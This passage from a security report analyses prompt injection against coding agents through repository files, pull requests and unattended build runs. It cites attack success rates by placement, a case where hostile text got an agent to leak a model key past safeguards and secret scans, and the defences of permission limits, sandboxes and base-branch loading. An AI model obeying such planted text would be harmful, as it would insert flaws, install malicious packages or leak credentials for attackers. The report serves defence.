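Day and colleagues also compared AGENTS.md with READMEs and source files. They call AGENTS.md the most successful of the three but publish no rate for it. In a side experiment, they put a hostile order in the README and a rule in AGENTS.md against running scripts found in the repository. The rule cut the share of sessions in which the order succeeded from 25.7% to 10.2%. Text in AGENTS.md therefore often prevailed over text in the README, at least when the two conflicted.

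Guo and colleagues compared hostile text in a README and in source code with hostile text at the end of the user's prompt. They did not test AGENTS.md, but instruction files also arrive in a user message, so the prompt is probably the closest substitute in their data. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 and count only runs where the agent had read the hostile text.

| What the hostile text asked for | In the user's prompt | In the README | In a code file |
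|---|---|---|---|
| Make a hidden list of the project's files | 100% | 86% | 19% |
| Add a database query with a security flaw | 100% | 79% | 11% |
| Copy the system's account file | 100% | 17% | 2% |
| Delete the account file | 66% | 0% | 0% |

Where an instruction appears matters most when the request looks harmful. An attack that asks the agent to copy the account file would lose most of its effectiveness if moved from the prompt to the README, while one that asks for a flawed query would lose only about a fifth. This complicates the argument for both sides. A guard on instruction files might stop the bluntest attacks, but a careful attacker would already have chosen a request that looks routine, which works nearly as well from the README.

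### Limiting what the agent can do

The alternative, limiting what agents can do, is attractive mainly because the limits apply wherever the text came from. Bouras and colleagues tested one form of it, called CapScope. Before any agent reads the project's contents, a separate model call is given only the user's request and the file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. It then gives each agent only the permissions within that limit that its job requires, and checks every tool call against them. For instance, the agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, even if a hostile line in the test output tells it to.

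With no limits, the attacks succeeded in 47 of 75 runs. An ordinary list of forbidden commands and files barely helped, with 46 successes, because the attacks used actions that no such list would forbid. One set of permissions fitted to the task reduced the number to 33, and CapScope, which gives each agent separate permissions, reduced it to 3. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs under CapScope, but the harness blocked nearly all of them.

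CapScope moderately reduced the agents' performance. They completed 68 of 75 repairs with it, compared with 72 without limits, and the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because they kept retrying actions that the harness had refused.

All three remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a permission could be broader than the job needed, or that the hostile text could influence how the coordinating agent described a job and so which permissions it passed on. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that limiting actions and protecting instruction files are not simple substitutes, since the coordinating agent also reads the instructions.

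CapScope checks the command an agent requests, but not what the command does once it is running. If a task requires running the project's tests, the harness allows them, and the tests can contain any code. A sandbox is meant for this case because its limits apply to every process inside it, including any that a test starts. There seem to be few measurements of how many repository attacks an ordinary sandbox stops. AI Now Institute cites two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's own sandbox that researchers disclosed in 2026, and argues that an attacker who can already run code inside a sandbox is well placed to look for a way out. Friendly Fire did not attempt an escape, so the argument shows that sandboxes can fail, but not how often they do.

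A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. The shell in 0DIN's test ran as the developer and could read every key stored in the developer's environment, including those for cloud services and GitHub. Keeping such keys off the machine where the agent works is the easiest of these measures, and it still helps if the sandbox fails. But an agent that has to publish a branch needs some GitHub credential, which an attacker can misuse. A key that works for a single repository and expires within the hour is much less useful to an attacker than the developer's own.

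Restricting the network to approved addresses makes stolen data harder to send out. It would probably have kept 0DIN's shell from reaching the attacker, and it would have blocked outgoing connections from the packages in the llms.txt study. It might not have prevented their installation, because a developer who lets an agent install packages has to approve the package registry's address, and the agents presumably found the packages there. Stolen data can also be sent to an approved address. A network limit can't distinguish a legitimate upload from a theft to the same site, and neither can CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues say is not designed to keep secrets.

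### The flaw that leaves the sandbox

An agent may do damage without taking any forbidden action, by writing insecure code. One of the requests in Guo and colleagues' tests was to add a function that pastes whatever a user types straight into a database query. This well-known flaw, called SQL injection, lets a hostile visitor write their own query and read or change other people's data. GPT-5.4 complied in 79% of the runs in which it read the request in the README. The function is harmless in the sandbox, which has no visitors, but it becomes dangerous after a developer merges it and the company puts it on a public server, possibly months later.

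Bouras and colleagues open with a similar hypothetical. A hostile message in the test output leads an agent to replace a program's key for signing login tokens with one the attacker knows. The edit is to an ordinary source file and needs no network access. CapScope would block it if the agent that read the message only runs tests, but some agent in the group must be able to edit the source code for the group to repair anything.

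Instruction files can have this effect too. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes how malicious text in rules files leads an agent to use software packages that don't exist. In one set of tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average success rate by one measure was between 74% and 83%, depending on where the text appeared in the file. An attacker who then registered the invented name could supply the package, much as the llms.txt researchers did with names they found in other companies' documentation.

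The remaining defence against such code is review before merging. But people who check their own agent's work are looking for honest mistakes, and they have little reason to suspect that a stranger chose one of the lines.

### Training models to rank their sources

Another alternative is to train the model to put the system message and the user's requests ahead of anything a tool returns, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The model can then use a sentence in a web page or a test result as information without obeying it.

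Recent models have become much better at resisting hostile text. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, which used the same hostile text every time, attacks succeeded in 0.6% of cases on GPT-5.6 and never on Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12.2% on GPT-5.4 and 67% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate set of tests, the researchers trained a small model to write better attacks. It succeeded in a third of cases on GPT-5.4, where three ready-made attacks had failed completely, even though it had been trained only against an older model. The near-zero rates in the coding tests may therefore depend on the particular text used, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

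Warnings in the prompt can strengthen the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues added such warnings to a set of cases where attacks usually worked and reduced the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their ordinary tasks. Separate safety classifiers left the rate at about 44%.

The any-text objection weakens to the extent that models learn to rank text by its source. Such ranking lowers the authority of READMEs, comments and test output, but not of instruction files, which arrive with the user's requests. The more reliably models ignore instructions in those other places, the more an attacker gains by putting them in AGENTS.md. The earlier results on role spoofing are a reason for caution, because the models in those tests judged a request mostly by its content and hardly by its source.

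A toolmaker could present AGENTS.md to agents as information rather than instructions, but agents would then probably ignore many of the conventions that maintainers write it for. Xu and Wu instead added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working modules. A user can thus lower the authority of a project's file on one kind of question without lowering it on others. A similar sentence might prevent project files from authorising installations or changes of settings, but Xu and Wu did not test that. Their files were also only out of date, whereas someone writing a hostile file would try to persuade the agent to disregard the sentence.

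### Would the developer have run the code anyway?

Another objection is that instruction files, though powerful, add no risk. Someone who clones a project usually means to build it and run its tests. A hostile author can put malicious code in the build scripts or tests, where it will run without a model having to follow any instructions. On this view, a hostile AGENTS.md gives the author nothing new against a user who trusts the project enough to run it, and a user who doesn't trust it that much shouldn't be running it at all. OpenAI reasoned similarly about NVIDIA's report of a malicious dependency.

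This is right for many sessions. The user in 0DIN's test wanted the project running, and a person who followed the same setup notes and error message would have started the same script. The agent made the attack quicker and less visible, but it didn't create the danger. Approving an instruction file also does little to protect someone who is about to run the project's tests on the same machine with the same keys.

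The objection fails when the user only wants to read. People look at unfamiliar code to learn from it, to decide whether to depend on it, or to check it for malware, and they may not intend to run it. Day and colleagues tested this case by having a user ask the agent to explain what a project did and how it was organised, which requires neither running the project's commands nor trusting its build. With a hostile instruction at the top of the README, the agent ran the attacker's script in about a third of 1,261 sessions across 100 repositories. The rate was 44% in the simplest projects and 26.5% in the most elaborate. The harness let the agent run commands without asking permission, and the model was not among the strongest, so a current agent with permission prompts would probably do better.

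Friendly Fire is a less clear example. "Security testing" could reasonably include running a project's own checks, so the agents did not obviously exceed the request. Still, asking for a security review of a stranger's library shows that the user doesn't yet trust it.

The objection also depends on the agent and the build having the same access, but careful developers often separate them. They may build an unfamiliar project in a container that holds no passwords while the agent runs on their laptop, signed in to their email and cloud accounts. A hostile instruction could then reach the laptop and those accounts, which a hostile test confined to the container could not.

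When an agent only needs to read a repository, the simplest protection is to give it tools for opening and searching files but no shell. In Day and colleagues' tests, this would have stopped the script from running, whichever file contained the instruction to run it, whereas an approval prompt for AGENTS.md would not have covered instructions in the README. Hostile text could still change what the agent reports. For example, the agent may leave a suspicious file out of its summary, and a user relying on that summary to decide whether to run the project may then run it.

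## Pull requests and unattended runs

Many maintainers want an agent to review every pull request unattended, or to fix a reported bug overnight. They usually run it on a build server, a machine that automatically tests and packages a project when somebody proposes a change. Nobody is there to answer folder trust prompts or give approvals tied to a file's contents. The proposed change may come from a stranger, and the server may hold credentials for publishing packages or using a cloud account.

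Suppose a small library has an agent review each pull request. A stranger opens one that corrects two spelling mistakes and adds an instruction to AGENTS.md for agents to install a package before they start. The package steals credentials. The outcome depends mostly on whether the agent loads the stranger's version of AGENTS.md or the maintainers', and on which credentials are on the machine.

### How GitHub treats workflow files

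GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, is a good precedent because everyone involved treats some of its repository files as code. A workflow is a file in the .github/workflows folder that lists jobs to run when a set event occurs, such as a new pull request. GitHub runs the jobs on a runner, which is normally a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive the repository's contents, a GitHub access token, cloud credentials and keys for publishing packages.

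Strangers can't push to a project, so they work in a fork, their own copy on GitHub, and open a pull request from there. In April 2021, after people had used pull requests to mine cryptocurrency on GitHub's machines, GitHub (2021) began requiring someone with write access to approve workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request before they run. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises maintainers to inspect the changes first, watching especially for edits in the workflows folder. GitHub also gives ordinary runs on a fork's pull request a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets from them. It has separate permissions for changing workflow files and changing other contents, which is reflected in the list of permissions in Anthropic's *Security*, a guide to Claude Code's official GitHub action.

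Some jobs, such as labelling a pull request, need more than a read-only token. GitHub has another trigger for these, pull_request_target, which runs the target repository's workflow file with the project's secrets and write access, without waiting for approval. This is reasonably safe if the workflow doesn't use the fork's files. If it checks them out and executes them, a stranger's code runs with the project's privileges, a vulnerability that GitHub calls a "pwn request".

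The hackerbot-claw attacks of February 2026 showed how much damage this can do. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for build servers, describes the attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner, in *hackerbot-claw* (2026). The attacker stole an access token through a pull_request_target workflow and used it to push a commit nineteen minutes later. Trivy's maker reported that the attacker also used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file in a marketplace for editor extensions.

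Most of GitHub's rules could apply to instruction files unchanged. When GitHub holds back a run, it also holds back any agent in that run, so it would only have to add AGENTS.md to the files it warns maintainers about. Withholding secrets limits what an attacker can steal, whichever file led to the theft. GitHub could also take AGENTS.md from the target repository, as it does with the workflow. Only the separate permission would need a new mechanism, because anyone who can edit a project's ordinary files can currently edit its AGENTS.md.

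Pwn requests are also a hazard for workflows that run agents, and a worse one. The attack normally requires the workflow to execute something from the fork, but an agent only has to read it. The workflow that loaded hackerbot-claw's hostile CLAUDE.md at ambient-code/platform used pull_request_target, checked out the fork, had write permission and let any GitHub user start it. StepSecurity notes that none of Anthropic's official examples is set up this way.

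Claude Code refused to follow that file. The workflow also restricted it to four GitHub commands, three for reading and one for commenting, so if it had followed the file, it could have posted the false approval but could not have defaced the README or committed anything.

### What agents do when nobody can answer

Claude Code's action starts the agent without a terminal, so the trust dialog never appears. In May 2026 Utevsky reported that the action also enabled a project's MCP servers automatically. In his test, a repository's server started on the runner and sent out everything in its environment, including a secret he had planted. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* repeated the warning and reported that Anthropic had declined to act.

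That was true of the trust dialog, but Anthropic had already changed the action. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) dates the company's report of the same weakness to 12 February. An automated triage system first classed it as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened the report, eventually rated it medium, and confirmed a fix on 24 March, six weeks before Utevsky published. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751* lists 1.0.74 as the first safe version, but Tenable lists 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 is the safer minimum.

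Anthropic published its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), on 10 June. By then, projects that follow the action's moving version tag had received the fix, but projects pinned to an exact version had to update by hand. Utevsky recommends pinning, which protects a project if somebody tampers with the action but can also keep a known flaw in place.

The repair works much like the rule for pull_request_target. According to a comment in Anthropic's code, Claude Code's non-interactive mode trusts the folder it starts in and acts on the settings there before it checks any tool permissions. On a pull request, the action therefore replaces certain files with the versions from the base branch, the branch that the pull request would change. It deletes any of these files that the base branch doesn't have. Anthropic's first version of the repair covered only pull requests, so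 Utevsky's warning still applied to runs on other unreviewed branches.

The first list of files to restore included project settings but not CLAUDE.md. Anthropic later added the project's top-level CLAUDE.md, because attackers can use a changed instruction file for prompt injection. In late April, the developer mahangu (2026) pointed out in *restoreConfigFromBase covers nested CLAUDE.md* that the list still missed CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, and proposed searching for all of them. The list also omitted AGENTS.md, which made sense because Claude Code didn't read that file then. Since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md, so maintainers of those projects should check that their version of the action restores it.

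Anthropic also publishes a lower-level action that restores nothing and doesn't check who started the run. Anthropic makes the caller responsible for ensuring that the folder is trustworthy.

Gemini CLI can instead end an unattended run with an error. According to Google's documentation, this happens when folder trust is on and nobody has trusted the folder, unless the workflow sets a flag or an environment variable that trusts it for that session. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates a tightening of these rules to 24 April. Google's general documentation lists folder trust as off by default, but OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, which carries Google's advisory, applies the change to all Gemini CLI GitHub actions, so it is safer to test a workflow than to assume it will stop.

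Google advises projects whose workflows have stopped to set the trust variable, after first hardening any workflow that handles untrusted input. The error makes someone consider the risk once, while writing the workflow, but the resulting trust covers every later pull request, including those from strangers.

GitHub has taken opposite approaches in two of its own products. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs various agents inside GitHub Actions, saves the base branch's agent files and restores them before the agent starts. According to GitHub's *Restrict protected files/folders collection to active agentic engine* (2026), this is meant to keep forks from injecting instructions, and the files include AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. The title refers to a proposal to restore only the files the chosen agent reads, which a maintainer closed without merging.

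Copilot code review, by contrast, follows the pull request's own instructions. It began reading a project's main AGENTS.md in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026) and took its instructions from the base branch until 17 July. GitHub explained that the change lets teams test new instructions before merging them, and made no exception for forks. The same release put reviews behind a firewall by default, except on self-hosted runners. The firewall doesn't prevent a hostile line in AGENTS.md from causing Copilot to overlook a flaw.

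| Unattended agent | Whose instruction file it loads on a pull request |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, official action | The base branch's main CLAUDE.md; the spring 2026 list omitted subfolders and AGENTS.md |
| Claude Code, lower-level action | Whatever is in the folder |
| Gemini CLI, folder trust on | None until the workflow declares the folder trusted, then whatever is in it |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The base branch's |
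| Copilot code review | The pull request's |

### The stranger's pull request, rule by rule

If this is the stranger's first contribution and the workflow uses the ordinary trigger, the run waits for a maintainer's approval. The list of changes shows the new line in AGENTS.md, but a maintainer in a hurry may see two spelling corrections, find the workflows folder untouched, and approve. The default rule also applies only to newcomers, so a patient attacker can get one genuine correction merged and add the hostile line next time. Requiring approval for every outside contributor removes that loophole, but more runs have to wait.

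A scanner could check the file before anyone approves the run. It would reliably find hidden characters, but this line has none. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra write that malicious instruction files often produce no detections in scanners that look for known signatures, because the text is valid and contains no exploit. They recommend having a model assess what the file is meant to achieve, a service Google sells. Such a scanner might well flag an unexplained package, though the hostile text could manipulate the scanner's model too.

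False alarms matter less here than in a prompt that every developer sees. Workloft's scanner flagged 2.6% of genuine files. If a scanner flagged harmless changes at that rate and one change in a thousand were hostile, maintainers would get about 26 false alarms for each real one. That is tolerable if a maintainer only has to reread a short change after each alarm. But an alarm would be a poor reason to block a contributor automatically, and maintainers would still need to read the changes that the scanner didn't flag.

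If the run goes ahead, loading AGENTS.md from the base branch weakens the attack most. The agent gets the instructions that the maintainers have already merged, and sees the stranger's line only as part of the change under review. Merging serves as approval of the file's specific contents, so nobody has to answer a prompt on the build server.

The line can still do harm because a reviewing agent will read the change and may obey text it was only supposed to examine. The same pull request could also put malicious code in a test file, and the base branch's AGENTS.md may contain an instruction to run the tests.

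Teams that want to try out new instructions reasonably object to this rule, and GitHub changed Copilot to address that objection. A narrower exception would be enough. The harness could load the proposed AGENTS.md when the branch is in the project's own repository, where only people with write access can push, and the base branch's version when the branch comes from a fork. An attacker using a colleague's stolen account would still be able to get malicious instructions loaded.

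If the agent installs the package anyway, what can be stolen depends on what the runner holds. Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A reviewing agent has to read untrusted input and publish its review, so it should have no secrets. But publishing a review on GitHub requires a token, and calling the model normally requires a key.

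Removing credentials from only some of the agent's tools isn't enough. Microsoft's researchers found that Claude Code's action ran shell commands in a sandbox without the secrets, but its file-reading tool worked outside the sandbox and could still reach the model key. Their hostile text got the agent to reveal the key in an altered form that neither the model's safeguards nor GitHub's scan for leaked credentials caught. Anthropic blocked that route on 5 May 2026, six days after it was reported. The hostile text was the kind found in issues and comments, so no rule about AGENTS.md would have prevented the leak.

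Splitting the work between two jobs is a more reliable defense. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent only submits requests for actions, and a separate job with its own permissions carries them out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how that job applies an agent's code changes. By default, it rejects changes to instruction files, package manifests, and the file that assigns owners to parts of the project. It also rejects changes to the README and the contributing guide, because agents often load those as context. An agent misled by a stranger therefore can't easily leave instructions for the next one. But the second job can't check whether a review is honest, and its permissions allow it to post a false "no problems found".

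The last rule is to require an owner's approval before merging any change to an agent instruction file. GitHub can enforce this for files whose owners the project has named. Claude Code recommended it for CLAUDE.md after refusing hackerbot-claw's instructions. The review comes too late for a run that has already happened, but it protects later runs that load their instructions from the base branch. Once a stranger's line is merged there, the build server and every developer's agent will load it as the project's own guidance.

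The rule works only if the owner reads the change, and the pull requests that dos Santos and colleagues examined contained very little discussion of instruction files. The rule also has to cover more than one file name. If a CLAUDE.md imports a style guide that has no owner, a stranger's change to the guide needs only an ordinary review. Owner review doesn't stop someone who can bypass pull requests, as Trivy's attacker did by pushing directly to the repository with a stolen token.
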